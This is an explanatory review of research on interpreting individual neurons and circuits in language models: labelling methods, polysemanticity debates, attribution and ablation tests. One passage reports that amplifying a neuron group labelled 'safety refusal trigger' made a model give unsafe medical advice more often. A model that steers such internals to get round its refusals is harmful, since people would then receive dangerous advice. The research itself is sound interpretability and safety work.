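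Davies (2025), in *Decoding specialised feature neurons in LLMs with the final projection layer*, used a similar projection to find a "dog" neuron in Llama 3.1 8B. Forcing that neuron to a fixed activation made the chat version of the model always talk about dogs when asked about its favourite animal. This is strong evidence that the neuron can make the model talk about dogs. Testing whether it contributes to the model's usual answer would require measuring its activation on that question without forcing it, then ablating it and checking whether the answer changes.

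## Neurons with several triggers and neurons with two signs

Most of the methods so far give each neuron one label, which depends on the texts the researchers searched. Two years before OpenAI's project, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) how misleading such labels can be. BERT is an early Google language model that represents a text as vectors instead of continuing it.

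### One unit, different concepts in different texts

Bolukbasi and colleagues found the sentences in one text collection that most activated a unit of BERT, noted what they had in common, and then repeated this with other collections. Many units seemed to stand for one simple concept in one collection and a completely different concept in another. Someone who searched only one collection would have written a clear label and had no reason to doubt it. The same happened with directions, which are weighted combinations of units, so explaining directions instead of single units doesn't solve the problem.

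"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" traces the illusion partly to the text and partly to the geometry of BERT's vectors. Any ordinary text collection covers only a narrow slice of all possible English sentences. A made-up example shows how the geometry could also contribute. Suppose sentences are points on a map, with similar sentences close together, and a unit's activation is how far east a sentence lies. News stories fill the western half, and the easternmost ones are about sport. Novels fill the eastern half, and their easternmost sentences are dialogue. The unit's top examples would be about sport in the news collection and dialogue in the novels, though the unit represents neither. Almost any direction on this map would have top examples that share something, because neighbouring sentences are alike.

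Pooling the two collections would make things worse, because the top examples would all be dialogue and nobody would notice the sport. It's better to search each collection separately and check whether the same label fits both. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any hypothesis about a unit on several datasets. They also distinguish directions that track a concept everywhere from those that track it only in one dataset or one small region of the space, and they found tentative evidence that some directions track a concept everywhere.

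Later tools can still have this problem. Transluce improved on earlier tools by searching chatbot conversations as well as web pages. But if a neuron has one trigger in conversations and a stronger one in web pages, its published label may cover only the stronger one.

### Splitting a neuron's description into separate triggers

In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) try to describe each of a neuron's triggers separately, using several agents with different jobs. For example, a neuron might activate on both baseball and tax law.

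A hypothesis agent reads the passages that most activate the neuron, drawn from a million chatbot conversations and a large collection of web text. It then lists every plausible cue, for example "baseball innings, names of stadiums, tax deductions, deadlines for filing returns", whereas OpenAI's prompt required one short sentence at this step.

A decomposition agent then splits this text into conditions that each contain one claim, so a test could prove each one false. A clustering agent turns the conditions into vectors and groups the similar ones. In this example, conditions about innings and stadiums would form one group, and conditions about deductions and deadlines another.

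Finally, a refinement agent tries to improve one description from each group. The system scores each description by how well it predicts the neuron's activations on text the agents weren't given, using correlation as OpenAI did. The agent is given all the earlier descriptions and their scores, writes a new one, and repeats the process. If "baseball" scored 0.4 and "baseball innings" scored 0.5, the agent might next try "late innings of a close game". Liu and colleagues tracked 20 Llama neurons through this loop and found little further improvement after about five rounds.

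They tested NeuronScope on four layers in each of three models. The table shows averages over those layers.

| Model | Triggers per neuron | Score without refinement | Score with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.4 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Refinement raised the score in all 12 layers, by 0.05 to 0.10. This is good evidence that agents write better descriptions when they can see how well their previous attempts scored. It doesn't show that splitting the description helps, because the version without refinement splits it too. To test whether splitting helps, you'd compare several refined descriptions with a single description refined over the same five rounds.

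The number of triggers is also hard to interpret. NeuronScope groups pieces of a written explanation, so the count depends on what the hypothesis agent wrote and on which phrases have similar vectors. Liu and colleagues describe a neuron with one group for causation and another for the use of prepositions. Phrases like "because of" and "due to" belong in both groups, so the neuron might have one trigger that the system described in two ways. The count can also be too low. If the hypothesis agent misses a trigger such as tax law, the later agents won't add it, because they work only from its explanation.

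Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their results may depend on how varied the activating passages are, which is essentially the problem Bolukbasi and colleagues found. Testing a description on unseen passages doesn't solve this problem if they come from the same sort of text as the original ones.

Researchers who study image models have gone further by making new inputs. MAIA (Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) is an agent that can generate and edit images to test its hypotheses about a neuron. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) also describes experiments on vision neurons. Making new inputs lets an experimenter separate things that nearly always occur together. If all of a neuron's top images show a dog on grass, an agent can remove the dog and see whether the neuron still activates, even if the image collection has no suitable picture of an empty lawn.

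### Four ways for a neuron to activate

Neurons in newer models, like the Llama neurons that Transluce described, have another complication, because both factors in the activation can be negative. For an internal state $x$, such a neuron adds

$$\text{Swish}(g)\; h\; v, \qquad g = k \cdot x, \quad h = k' \cdot x, \quad \text{Swish}(g) = \frac{g}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

where $k$ and $k'$ are the reading vectors and $v$ is the output vector. Swish is another name for SiLU, and an MLP layer built this way is called SwiGLU. The number $g$ is known as the gate. When the gate is large and positive, Swish leaves it almost unchanged. When it is negative, Swish shrinks it to something between zero and about −0.28.

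The signs of $g$ and $h$ give four combinations. Two of them add $v$, and the other two subtract it.

Gerstner and Schütze built GLUScope to distinguish all four combinations. They ran OLMo-7B, an open model whose training data is also public, on about 20 million tokens. For each neuron, they counted how often each combination occurred and saved the 16 texts with the strongest activations for each combination. The website shows only a few selected neurons, but the data covers the whole model.

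Gerstner and Schütze's main example is neuron 9634 in the last layer. Its output vector points almost exactly towards the word "again", so a positive activation makes "again" more likely as the next word and a negative one makes it less likely. Both reading vectors point away from "again". The numbers in the table below are invented to show the size of each kind of activation, but the last column reports their findings.

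| $g$ | $h$ | Activation | Direct effect on "again" | Where the strongest activations occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.3 | More likely | No obvious pattern |
| 2 | −3 | −5.3 | Less likely | Before adverbs such as "meanwhile", "instead" and "later" |
| −2 | 3 | −0.7 | Less likely | No obvious pattern |
| −2 | −3 | 0.7 | More likely | Where "again" fits, as after "once" |

In the bottom row, the model's internal state already leans towards "again", so both reading vectors, which point the other way, give a negative number. These multiply to a small positive activation, and the neuron adds a bit more "again". Gerstner and Schütze think this helps when "again" is the right word and already ranks highly, but another word might still rank above it.

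The adverbs in the second row had no obvious connection to "again". The neuron might lower the score of "again" where a different adverb should come next. You could test this by ablating the neuron at those places and checking whether "again" becomes more likely.

A tool that records only the highest activations would have missed the neuron's clearest role. The top passages would include "door" followed by "often", and the end of "volcanoes" followed by "body", and an explainer would probably produce either no explanation or a spurious one. Adding the most negative passages would reveal the adverbs but not "once again", because a negative gate keeps the activations for that phrase weak.

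Projecting the output vector onto the vocabulary would immediately find "again". But that label alone would also mislead, because 67.7% of the neuron's activations are of the kind in the second row, which makes the word less likely. Only 17.3% are of the kind in the bottom row. This surprised Gerstner and Schütze, who had expected the two factors to usually have the same sign because the two reading vectors are so similar.

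This one hand-picked neuron doesn't show how many others behave like it. It's also unclear how much the weak activations matter. Tigges and colleagues zeroed the weak activations in a Qwen model and report that they restored reasoning with double-negative activations. This suggests that at least some of these activations matter more than their size implies.

Gerstner and Schütze also found that the more closely a neuron's second reading vector aligns with its output vector, the less often its gate is positive. The "again" neuron fits this pattern: the two vectors point in opposite directions, and the gate is positive at least two-thirds of the time. The correlation shows that what a neuron reads and what it writes aren't independent, though it doesn't show what any particular neuron is for.

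### The case that most neurons have one main job

NeuronScope and GLUScope suggest that neurons are harder to label than OpenAI assumed in its method. In October 2026, Cammarata argued nearly the opposite, estimating that roughly 90% of the "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main function. Each neuron has two poles, one for its positive activations and one for its negative activations. About 7% of poles have two related functions, and Cammarata's team doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

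The figure counts poles and would be lower for whole neurons. If the other 10% of poles were spread randomly across neurons, about 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) would have one main job at each end, and in some of those the two jobs would differ. Each pole also combines two of GLUScope's four cases. For example, the positive pole of the "again" neuron includes both "volcanoes" and "once again".

Whether that pole has one job, two or none depends on how far down its activation range you look, and Cammarata says this choice greatly affects the count. For example, one neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata studied small samples more closely, looking only at strong activations, and found that about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. That is a weaker claim than having one job, because a neuron could have three related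 jobs without being an arbitrary mixture.

Cammarata explains neurons with several triggers by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first learns to detect one thing during training and then comes to respond to related things as well. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Under superposition, by contrast, a neuron would respond to unrelated things because they rarely occur at the same time.

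NeuronScope would probably put "iy" and "do it yourself" in different groups and count two triggers, while Cammarata would count one job with an offshoot. So Llama's neurons could average five triggers by NeuronScope's count even if most of them have one main job by Cammarata's. The findings are about different models, and the two counts measure different things. To predict when the neuron will activate, you need to know both triggers, even if the connection between them makes sense.

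Some neurons that appear to have several triggers have a simple explanation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), quotes Cammarata's account of a neuron that activated on "pr", on web addresses containing scrambled-looking text, and on some Bengali. Cammarata decoded the scrambled text, which was in a standard encoding called Base64, and found words with "pr". The Bengali also translated into "pr" words. An explainer given only the raw text could easily have called this neuron polysemantic.

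In other cases, triggers that seem unrelated in the input have the same effect on what the model writes next. Cammarata reports that the Titanic neuron's triggers are often places where the next word is "boat". The labelling tool missed this because it looked only at the text before each activation.

### How much a shared theme proves

People who look hard enough can usually find a common theme in a list of passages, and the BERT results show that the theme may hold only for that list. A theme is more convincing if it predicts the neuron's response to other inputs. Cammarata's best-known example, the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1, does fairly well on this test. If it really detects a V shape, it should respond to other pointed things and ignore round ones. It responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames and the corners of pool tables, while round shapes suppress it. Hindustan Times reports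 that a dobermann's face doesn't activate it either, and the label "cats and cars" wouldn't have predicted any of these results.

According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (2026), Cammarata revised the essay on October 30 to clarify that the neuron still detects both cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share. IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda thinks several of the essay's other examples still look polysemantic, and that he doesn't think the work significantly changes the big picture of interpretability.

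Mowshowitz also warns against treating the rise from OpenAI's 1.7% to 90% as a direct measure of improvement. Cammarata's 70% for GPT-2 XL is a better comparison because it covers the same model, but a change in standards could still explain much of the difference.

Tigges and colleagues offer a less subjective way of counting. They trace which parts of the model drive a neuron's activation and which parts use its output, then sort cases with similar connections into groups they call modes. If "iy" and "do it yourself" activated a neuron by different routes but later layers used its output in the same way, this method could show that, whereas comparing the passages could not.

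They find that most neurons in their Qwen model either have one mode or have one that accounts for nearly all of their effect. They also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. One has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. (Both "Colorado" and "tornado" end in "ado", so Cammarata might call even this an offshoot.)

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write descriptions and tested whether these predict the neurons' behaviour. A judge model that read a description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would activate on a passage. The test was easier than this figure suggests, because the comparison passages were random text, which seldom resembles a neuron's triggers closely without activating it. Predicting the activation at each token was harder. When they ablated a neuron and put predicted activations in its place, they undid 73% of the damage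 that could be undone. Like OpenAI's ablation score, this measure doesn't test whether the description covers the neuron's effect.

In perhaps the most impressive test, a model used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. A description that only summarised the top passages probably wouldn't have made this possible. But the result also shows that even a collection this large doesn't contain the text that activates these neurons most.

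testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, replies to both Goodfire pieces that how interpretable a model looks depends on the text you study it with. People want to interpret models partly so that they can anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody has tested. A neuron that has one job on ordinary web text could have another in exactly those situations, and the 90% estimate can't rule this out.

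### What a neuron adds, whatever activated it

Shone and Dunlap, working with Anthropic, avoid some of these arguments by looking at what neurons add to the model's internal state. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time.

To read the concepts in an output vector, they use a method called the J-lens, from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. As Elie, in *J-space, open models*, explains it, you nudge the internal state at one layer and record how the final layer's state changes in response. Averaging over many prompts and positions gives a matrix $J_\ell$ for layer $\ell$. For a neuron in that layer, the J-lens then gives a score to every token:

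$$w = W_U\, J_\ell\, v$$

Unlike vocabulary projection, the J-lens includes the average influence of later layers, so it should work better in early layers. But a contribution that later layers use only in unusual contexts would mostly disappear in that average.

A neuron has only one output vector, so it can't add "John" in one context and "lasagne" in another. It could add both every time if the vector pointed partly towards each, but Shone and Dunlap found that such mixtures are rare. Their result doesn't conflict with NeuronScope's, because a neuron could have five unrelated triggers and make the same contribution each time.

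The "John" neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs because it responds both to prompts about a password cracker and to prompts about the fourth Gospel, but its one effect on the output is to promote "John". Shone and Dunlap found that when its gate is positive, its activation is always negative, so it promotes "John" by subtracting its output vector. Someone who projected the vector without checking the activation's sign could have concluded that the neuron suppresses "John".

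Even so, it's debatable whether the neuron has a single meaning. John the Ripper and John the Evangelist share little besides a name, so the neuron has one meaning only if "John" counts as a single concept. The same choice could affect the 1% figure, because that figure depends on which pairs of concepts the researchers considered unrelated.

Shone and Dunlap then tried using neurons for safety work, selecting them by both what activates them and what they contribute. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. So both kinds of label can help people find useful neurons, even if neither kind fully describes them.

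Nanda's other objection would apply even if every neuron had one clear meaning. A neuron's effect may depend on which other neurons are active, so understanding part of what it does can't guarantee a complete picture. Hindustan Times reports the example of a neuron that recognises pointed objects, which could be part of a plan to take over the world when it activates together with a neuron that represents socks.

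## Tracing and labelling groups of neurons that act together

The tools described so far label neurons first, and people work out later which ones matter. In circuit tracing, researchers first choose an output, such as the answer "Austin", and find the neurons that contributed to it, then describe only those. They call these neurons and the connections between them a circuit.

Most work on circuits used SAE features or similar units, because researchers thought neurons were too hard to interpret. In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* showed that neurons can produce circuits about as small as those built from such units. In April, the same team's *ADAG* automated how a circuit's neurons are grouped and described. In August, Patel, Zhang and Hu tried a simpler method in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, in which a language model reads the labels and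 sorts them into groups.

### Estimating each neuron's effect

The most direct way to find the important neurons would be to ablate them one at a time. Every neuron has an activation at every token, so a 20-token question would take about nine million runs of Llama-3.1-8B. Arora and colleagues instead use attribution, as Transluce's interface does, to estimate all the effects at once. When there are two prompts to compare, the estimate for neuron $i$ is

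$$\text{Attr}(i) = \big(a_i(x) - a_i(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}$$

Here $m$ measures the output of interest, and the fraction is the rate at which $m$ changes with the neuron's activation. The prompts $x$ and $x'$ differ in one respect. For example, they could be "The parents" and "The parent", with $m$ being the score of "are" minus the score of "is". If the neuron's activation is 3 on the first prompt and 1 on the second, and the rate is 0.2, its attribution is 0.4. If there is no second prompt, zero replaces $a_i(x')$, which gives the simpler version described earlier.

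The rate is exact only for tiny changes. An older method, integrated gradients, therefore averages the rate over several activations between the two values, which took ten passes through the model in these experiments. Arora and colleagues get better results from RelP, which needs only one pass. RelP treats the model's nonlinear parts as multipliers fixed at their values on this prompt. The remaining computation is mostly addition and scaling, so a single rate is enough.

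RelP makes one more correction for Llama's neurons because each activation is the product of two factors. If the factors are 2 and 3, the activation is 6, but the standard calculation credits 6 to each factor, or 12 in total. RelP halves both amounts so that the total credit equals the activation.

RelP's simplifications leave out some real effects. It holds fixed how much each attention head draws on each earlier token, so it doesn't count the effect a neuron has by redirecting attention. The circuit could therefore omit some neurons that matter.

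### Testing whether the selected neurons are enough

Arora and colleagues return to the unmodified model to check the selection. They use a grammar benchmark of unfinished sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the next word should be "have", not "has". They rank neurons by attribution on 300 pairs of sentences, keep the top ones, and test them on 40 other pairs. A neuron that matters at two different tokens counts twice.

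In the first test, they fix every MLP neuron outside the circuit at its average activation and see whether the model still prefers the right verb. With $M$ for the full model, $C$ for the model with only the circuit intact and $\varnothing$ for the model with every neuron ablated, the score is

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

In the second test, they ablate only the circuit and replace $m(C)$ with the result. They call this score completeness, although lower is better. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

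Suppose the full model scores the right verb 4 points higher than the wrong one, and this lead falls to 0.5 with every neuron ablated. If the lead is 3.9 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 3.4/3.5, or about 0.97. If the lead is 0.7 with only the circuit ablated, completeness is 0.2/3.5, or about 0.06.

About 200 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B score almost perfectly on both tests. This is strong evidence that attribution finds neurons that matter, because the tests measure the model's output. But the attention layers still run during the tests, and the averages preserve whatever the test sentences have in common. The 200 neurons distinguish singular from plural, which is only a small part of what the model does with a sentence.

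Circuits made from SAE features are about the same size as circuits made from neurons. Earlier comparisons treated the numbers in an MLP layer's output as neurons, which partly explains why they favoured SAEs. Using the neurons' activations instead made neuron circuits about 100 times smaller. SAE features still had a slight advantage with integrated gradients, but not with RelP. Results for two Gemma models were similar. Neurons also have the advantage of being part of the model, whereas an SAE only approximates the model's internal state and leaves some of it unexplained.

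Even a small circuit can be too large for a person to follow. When Arora and colleagues also removed connections between neurons, they had to keep roughly 100,000 connections among 1,000 neurons to get a faithfulness above 0.8. They list the number of neurons as a limitation and say researchers need better ways to group them.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Arora and colleagues then traced how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Anthropic had studied this task in its own models using learned features. A model seems to first identify Texas as the state containing Dallas, and then Austin as the capital of Texas.

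For the Dallas question, 257 neurons had an attribution of at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens. The researchers left out 12 neurons that seemed to be active on everything. They then used Transluce's 2024 descriptions to pick out 23 neurons by hand and sort them into six groups, called "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The "Dallas" group has only two neurons, one of which responds mainly to Houston.

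The researchers tested the groups by multiplying each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" could change the model's top answer, and the changes in the other five fit their labels. For example, when the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named a state capital, but for a different state.

The experiment supports the two-step account, but it is weaker evidence of how good the labels are in general. The researchers chose the 23 neurons because their descriptions looked meaningful, and left the other 234 out of the diagram. They also chose a separate multiplier for each group, which made it easier to find one that changed the answer.

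One neuron from the "say a capital" group, described as responding to the word "is" in text about state capitals, had a large effect by itself. By setting its activation between zero and twice the normal value, the researchers could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions. In the Stanford audit, no single neuron changed GPT-2 XL's answer. The two studies used different models and tasks, but they also chose neurons differently. The "say a capital" neurons were chosen by attribution, which picks out those with the largest estimated effects. The audit's interchange test was also harder to pass.

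### Labels that miss a neuron's job in arithmetic

The 2024 labels were useful for the capitals questions, but much less so when Arora and colleagues traced 10,000 addition problems with numbers from 0 to 99. They looked for neurons that contribute to the answer only when the sum ends in a certain digit. They calculated how often a neuron has a higher attribution on a problem whose sum ends in, say, 1 than on a problem whose sum doesn't. A neuron unrelated to the last digit would score 0.5.

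| Sum ends in | Score | The neuron's 2024 label, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | The word "and" before lists |
| 5 | 0.995 | Numerical information |
| 7 | 0.990 | Years such as 2017 or 1797, in text about US presidents or history |

None of these labels mentions addition. The third comes closest, since both example years end in 7, but a reader wouldn't guess from it that the neuron helps the model work out 23 + 14.

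As a check, the researchers searched for neurons that track the remainder after division by numbers other than 10. They found none for 3, 7 or 9, and only one each for 2 and 5, which both divide 10. The pattern for last digits is therefore unlikely to be a chance result of searching so many neurons.

The labels aren't necessarily wrong, because a neuron's strongest activations on web pages and in chatbot conversations may have nothing to do with sums. But the problem affects anyone who finds a circuit by attribution and then looks up its neurons in an existing database, because the labels there describe text other than the task used for attribution.

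### Grouping neurons by what they depend on and what they change

*ADAG* replaces the old labels with descriptions based on the task. For each neuron and each prompt, it estimates how much of the neuron's activation comes from each token in the prompt and how much the neuron adds to the score of each likely next token. These two lists of estimates make up the neuron's attribution profile.

Both lists can include effects at a distance. Arora and colleagues sampled 128 neurons per layer and found that the eight preceding tokens explain most of a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. They also found that the layer 0 neuron that contributes most to a prediction is at an earlier token more than half the time, and vocabulary projection would miss that contribution.

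ADAG then groups neurons with similar profiles. It calculates how similar two neurons' input lists are and how similar their output lists are, treats any negative similarity as zero, and combines the two numbers with a harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{2\,s_{\text{in}}\,s_{\text{out}}}{s_{\text{in}} + s_{\text{out}}}$$

If two neurons have an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5, but the harmonic mean is 0.18. If one neuron promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, their output similarity is negative, and $S$ is zero however similar their inputs are. With 64 groups, almost none of the pairs within a group had completely opposite effects, compared with 10% to 23% for standard clustering methods. The researchers set the number of groups by hand, so the method doesn't show how many there really are.

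The explainer makes up to 20 attempts at each group's input and output descriptions. To score an output description, Claude Haiku 4.5 reads it along with the prompts and their likely next tokens, and predicts the group's effect on each token on a scale from −10 to 10. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real contributions. Claude Opus 4.6 then condenses the two descriptions into a label of one to three words.

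### Following one group

Group 44 is labelled "Dallas Texas", but its full descriptions are vaguer. The input description covers mentions of places, such as "Dallas" and "Virginia Beach", and also "hard drinks", which has nothing to do with questions about state capitals. The output description starts with US state capitals and cities in general.

Arora and colleagues tested the groups by ablating them on the Dallas question:

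| Group ablated | Most likely answers |
|---|---|
| None | Austin 96.5% |
| 44, "Dallas Texas" | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
| 2, "capital city first token" | Texas 93.4%, Oklahoma 3.2% |
| 59, "not[southern capitals]" | Austin 98.4% |

Without group 44, the model still tends to name capitals but less reliably picks the right state. (Atlanta is a capital, and "Oklahoma" could be the start of "Oklahoma City".) Without group 2, it names the right state instead of its capital. On another question, where the answer is Sacramento, ablating group 2 made "California" the top answer at 87.1%. Each ablation disrupts a different step, which is better evidence for the two steps than either result alone.

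An input-side label for group 44 would have left out its effect on the output. ADAG measures that effect and describes it separately, for a set of neurons large enough to change the answer. Both are improvements on labelling neurons one at a time.

Ablating most of the groups has little effect, though. Of the 25 groups that the researchers ablated on the Dallas question, 22 changed the probability of "Austin" by less than 2.5 percentage points, including ones with labels like "Hawaii Hilo" and "Iowa Cedar Rapids". Other groups may make up for a missing one, or the attributions may overstate these groups' effects.

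The addition results are similar. The labels are much closer to the task than the 2024 ones, and include "correct even sums" and "sums near 42". But when the researchers ablated or doubled each group in the circuit for 18 + 24, the top answer was still 42 every time. The label "sums near 42" is incomplete, because the group is also active when the sum is around 140.

Arora and colleagues also studied a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to give unsafe medical advice. Changing the activations of some groups made unsafe answers much more or less common, but the direction of the effect did not always match the group's label. For example, doubling the activations of a group labelled "safety refusal trigger" made unsafe answers more common.

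### How good the two descriptions are

To compare the explainer with a person, Arora and colleagues used eight groups that people had put together by hand for the Dallas question. A human expert saw the same evidence as the explainer and wrote both kinds of description. The simulators' scores for four of the groups, and the averages for all eight, were:

| Group | Input, human | Input, model | Output, human | Output, model |
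|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Texas | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| State | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Say Austin | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average of all eight | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The model did about as well as the expert on inputs and clearly better on outputs, but its scores are the best of 20 attempts. Claude Haiku 4.5 also wrote and graded the output descriptions, so the highest-scoring ones may use wording that works better for Haiku than for human readers.

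These scores also measure only how well the descriptions fit prompts the explainer has already seen. Transluce made a much broader claim for its 2024 descriptions, which it checked on held-out text. On a set of questions about state capitals, the description "promotes Texas when the question is about Dallas" could score almost perfectly even if the same neurons do something else in a recipe or a legal contract. ADAG's descriptions cover a neuron's role in one task, so a new task would need new descriptions.

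The short labels are even less reliable, because ADAG never scores them. They also vary between lists. Group 36 is "Los Angeles California" in one and "state tokens" in another, which would give readers quite different ideas of what the group does.

### Grouping neurons by their labels

Patel and colleagues group units with a language model instead of attribution profiles. GPT-5 mini describes each unit from five activating passages and a list of the tokens the unit promotes and suppresses. It then uses the descriptions to sort the units into named groups, and can leave out units that seem irrelevant. Patel and colleagues prompt it to separate units that represent a concept, such as Texas, from units that make the model under study say "Texas".

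This costs between 5 and 60 cents per circuit, depending on the number of units. A person might need an hour or two for the same work. Most of the experiments use features from transcoders in Gemma-2-2B. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input.

Patel and colleagues begin with two tests of the individual descriptions. In the first, a model is given the evidence about a feature and picks the right description out of ten. It succeeds 79.9% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. In the second, it reads a description and ten passages and picks the five passages that activate the feature. It scores 85.4%, where guessing would give 50%.

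The tests of whole groups are similar. A model writes a description of the group from its members' descriptions. Another call to the model then has to pick out the one group member among ten features, or the five passages among ten that activate a member. The researchers compared GPT-5 mini's groups with those that people had made for 15 circuits:

| Groups | Finding the member | Finding the passages |
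|---|---|---|
| Made by people | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

GPT-5 mini's groups do much better than the human ones at finding the member but about the same at finding passages. The first test probably favours GPT-5 mini, because the model grouped features with similar descriptions and such groups score higher on that test. A person might instead group two features because they do the same job in the circuit.

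The wrong options also come from features left out of every group. When GPT-5 mini has sorted every feature, those left over are the ones it classed as irrelevant, so they are easy to rule out. People grouped only about 34 features per circuit, so some of the wrong options in their test could have fitted the group well. This can't explain the whole gap, because GPT-5 mini still scored 80.8% when it grouped even fewer features than people did.

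The ranking changes little with a different model as judge, so the advantage isn't only due to GPT-5 mini scoring its own writing higher. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge, the scores for finding the member fall to 84.9% for GPT-5 mini's full groups and 58.3% for human ones.

On about 200 addition problems, GPT-5 mini produced 1,885 groups, but only 12 had names that referred to a step in the arithmetic. Most named something visible in the prompt, such as a digit or the plus sign. In a sample of 20 of the addition circuits, the groups still scored 87% on the test of finding the member and 70% on the test of finding the passages. Patel and colleagues conclude that the tests measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals anything about how the model works.

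The method did much better on 100 questions about the capitals of states and countries. In 97 of them, it found a group for the missing step, such as Texas. Suppressing that group made the right answer less likely and amplifying it made that answer more likely, so the group affects the output as its label suggests. This result is more convincing than the scores, though it helps that "Texas" is a concept with a name. A step in an addition may have no obvious name, and the passages that activate its group may not suggest one.

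The researchers also searched for circuits that nobody had thought to look for. They labelled the circuits for 1,000 unfinished passages from Wikipedia, and another model picked ten for people to read. Two were interesting. In one, the model continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Groups related to rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, and the model went on to write about the Flathead River. This might mean it had planned ahead, but "Fork" after "North" already suggests a river.

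### Fewer groups for neurons

When Patel and colleagues repeated the capitals experiment with neurons, GPT-5 mini grouped only 21.6% of them, compared with 60.2% of the transcoder features. For the question about Burlington, it found a Vermont group among the transcoder features but not among the neurons. The percentages exaggerate the difference somewhat, because the researchers gave it about 148 neurons per question and only 45 features, and it grouped slightly more neurons than features (32 compared with 27).

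Patel and colleagues suggest that many neurons are left ungrouped because they don't represent a clean concept. Inadequate descriptions may be another cause. GPT-5 mini is given only what activates a neuron in general text and which tokens it directly promotes, not how it affects the particular answer. If a neuron's label was "the word 'and' before lists", GPT-5 mini could reasonably leave it out of a circuit for addition, even if the neuron contributed to every sum ending in 1. ADAG could group that neuron correctly because it compares attributions before anyone writes a label. Running both methods on the same neurons would help show how many of the ungrouped ones have no clear role and how many just have the wrong description.
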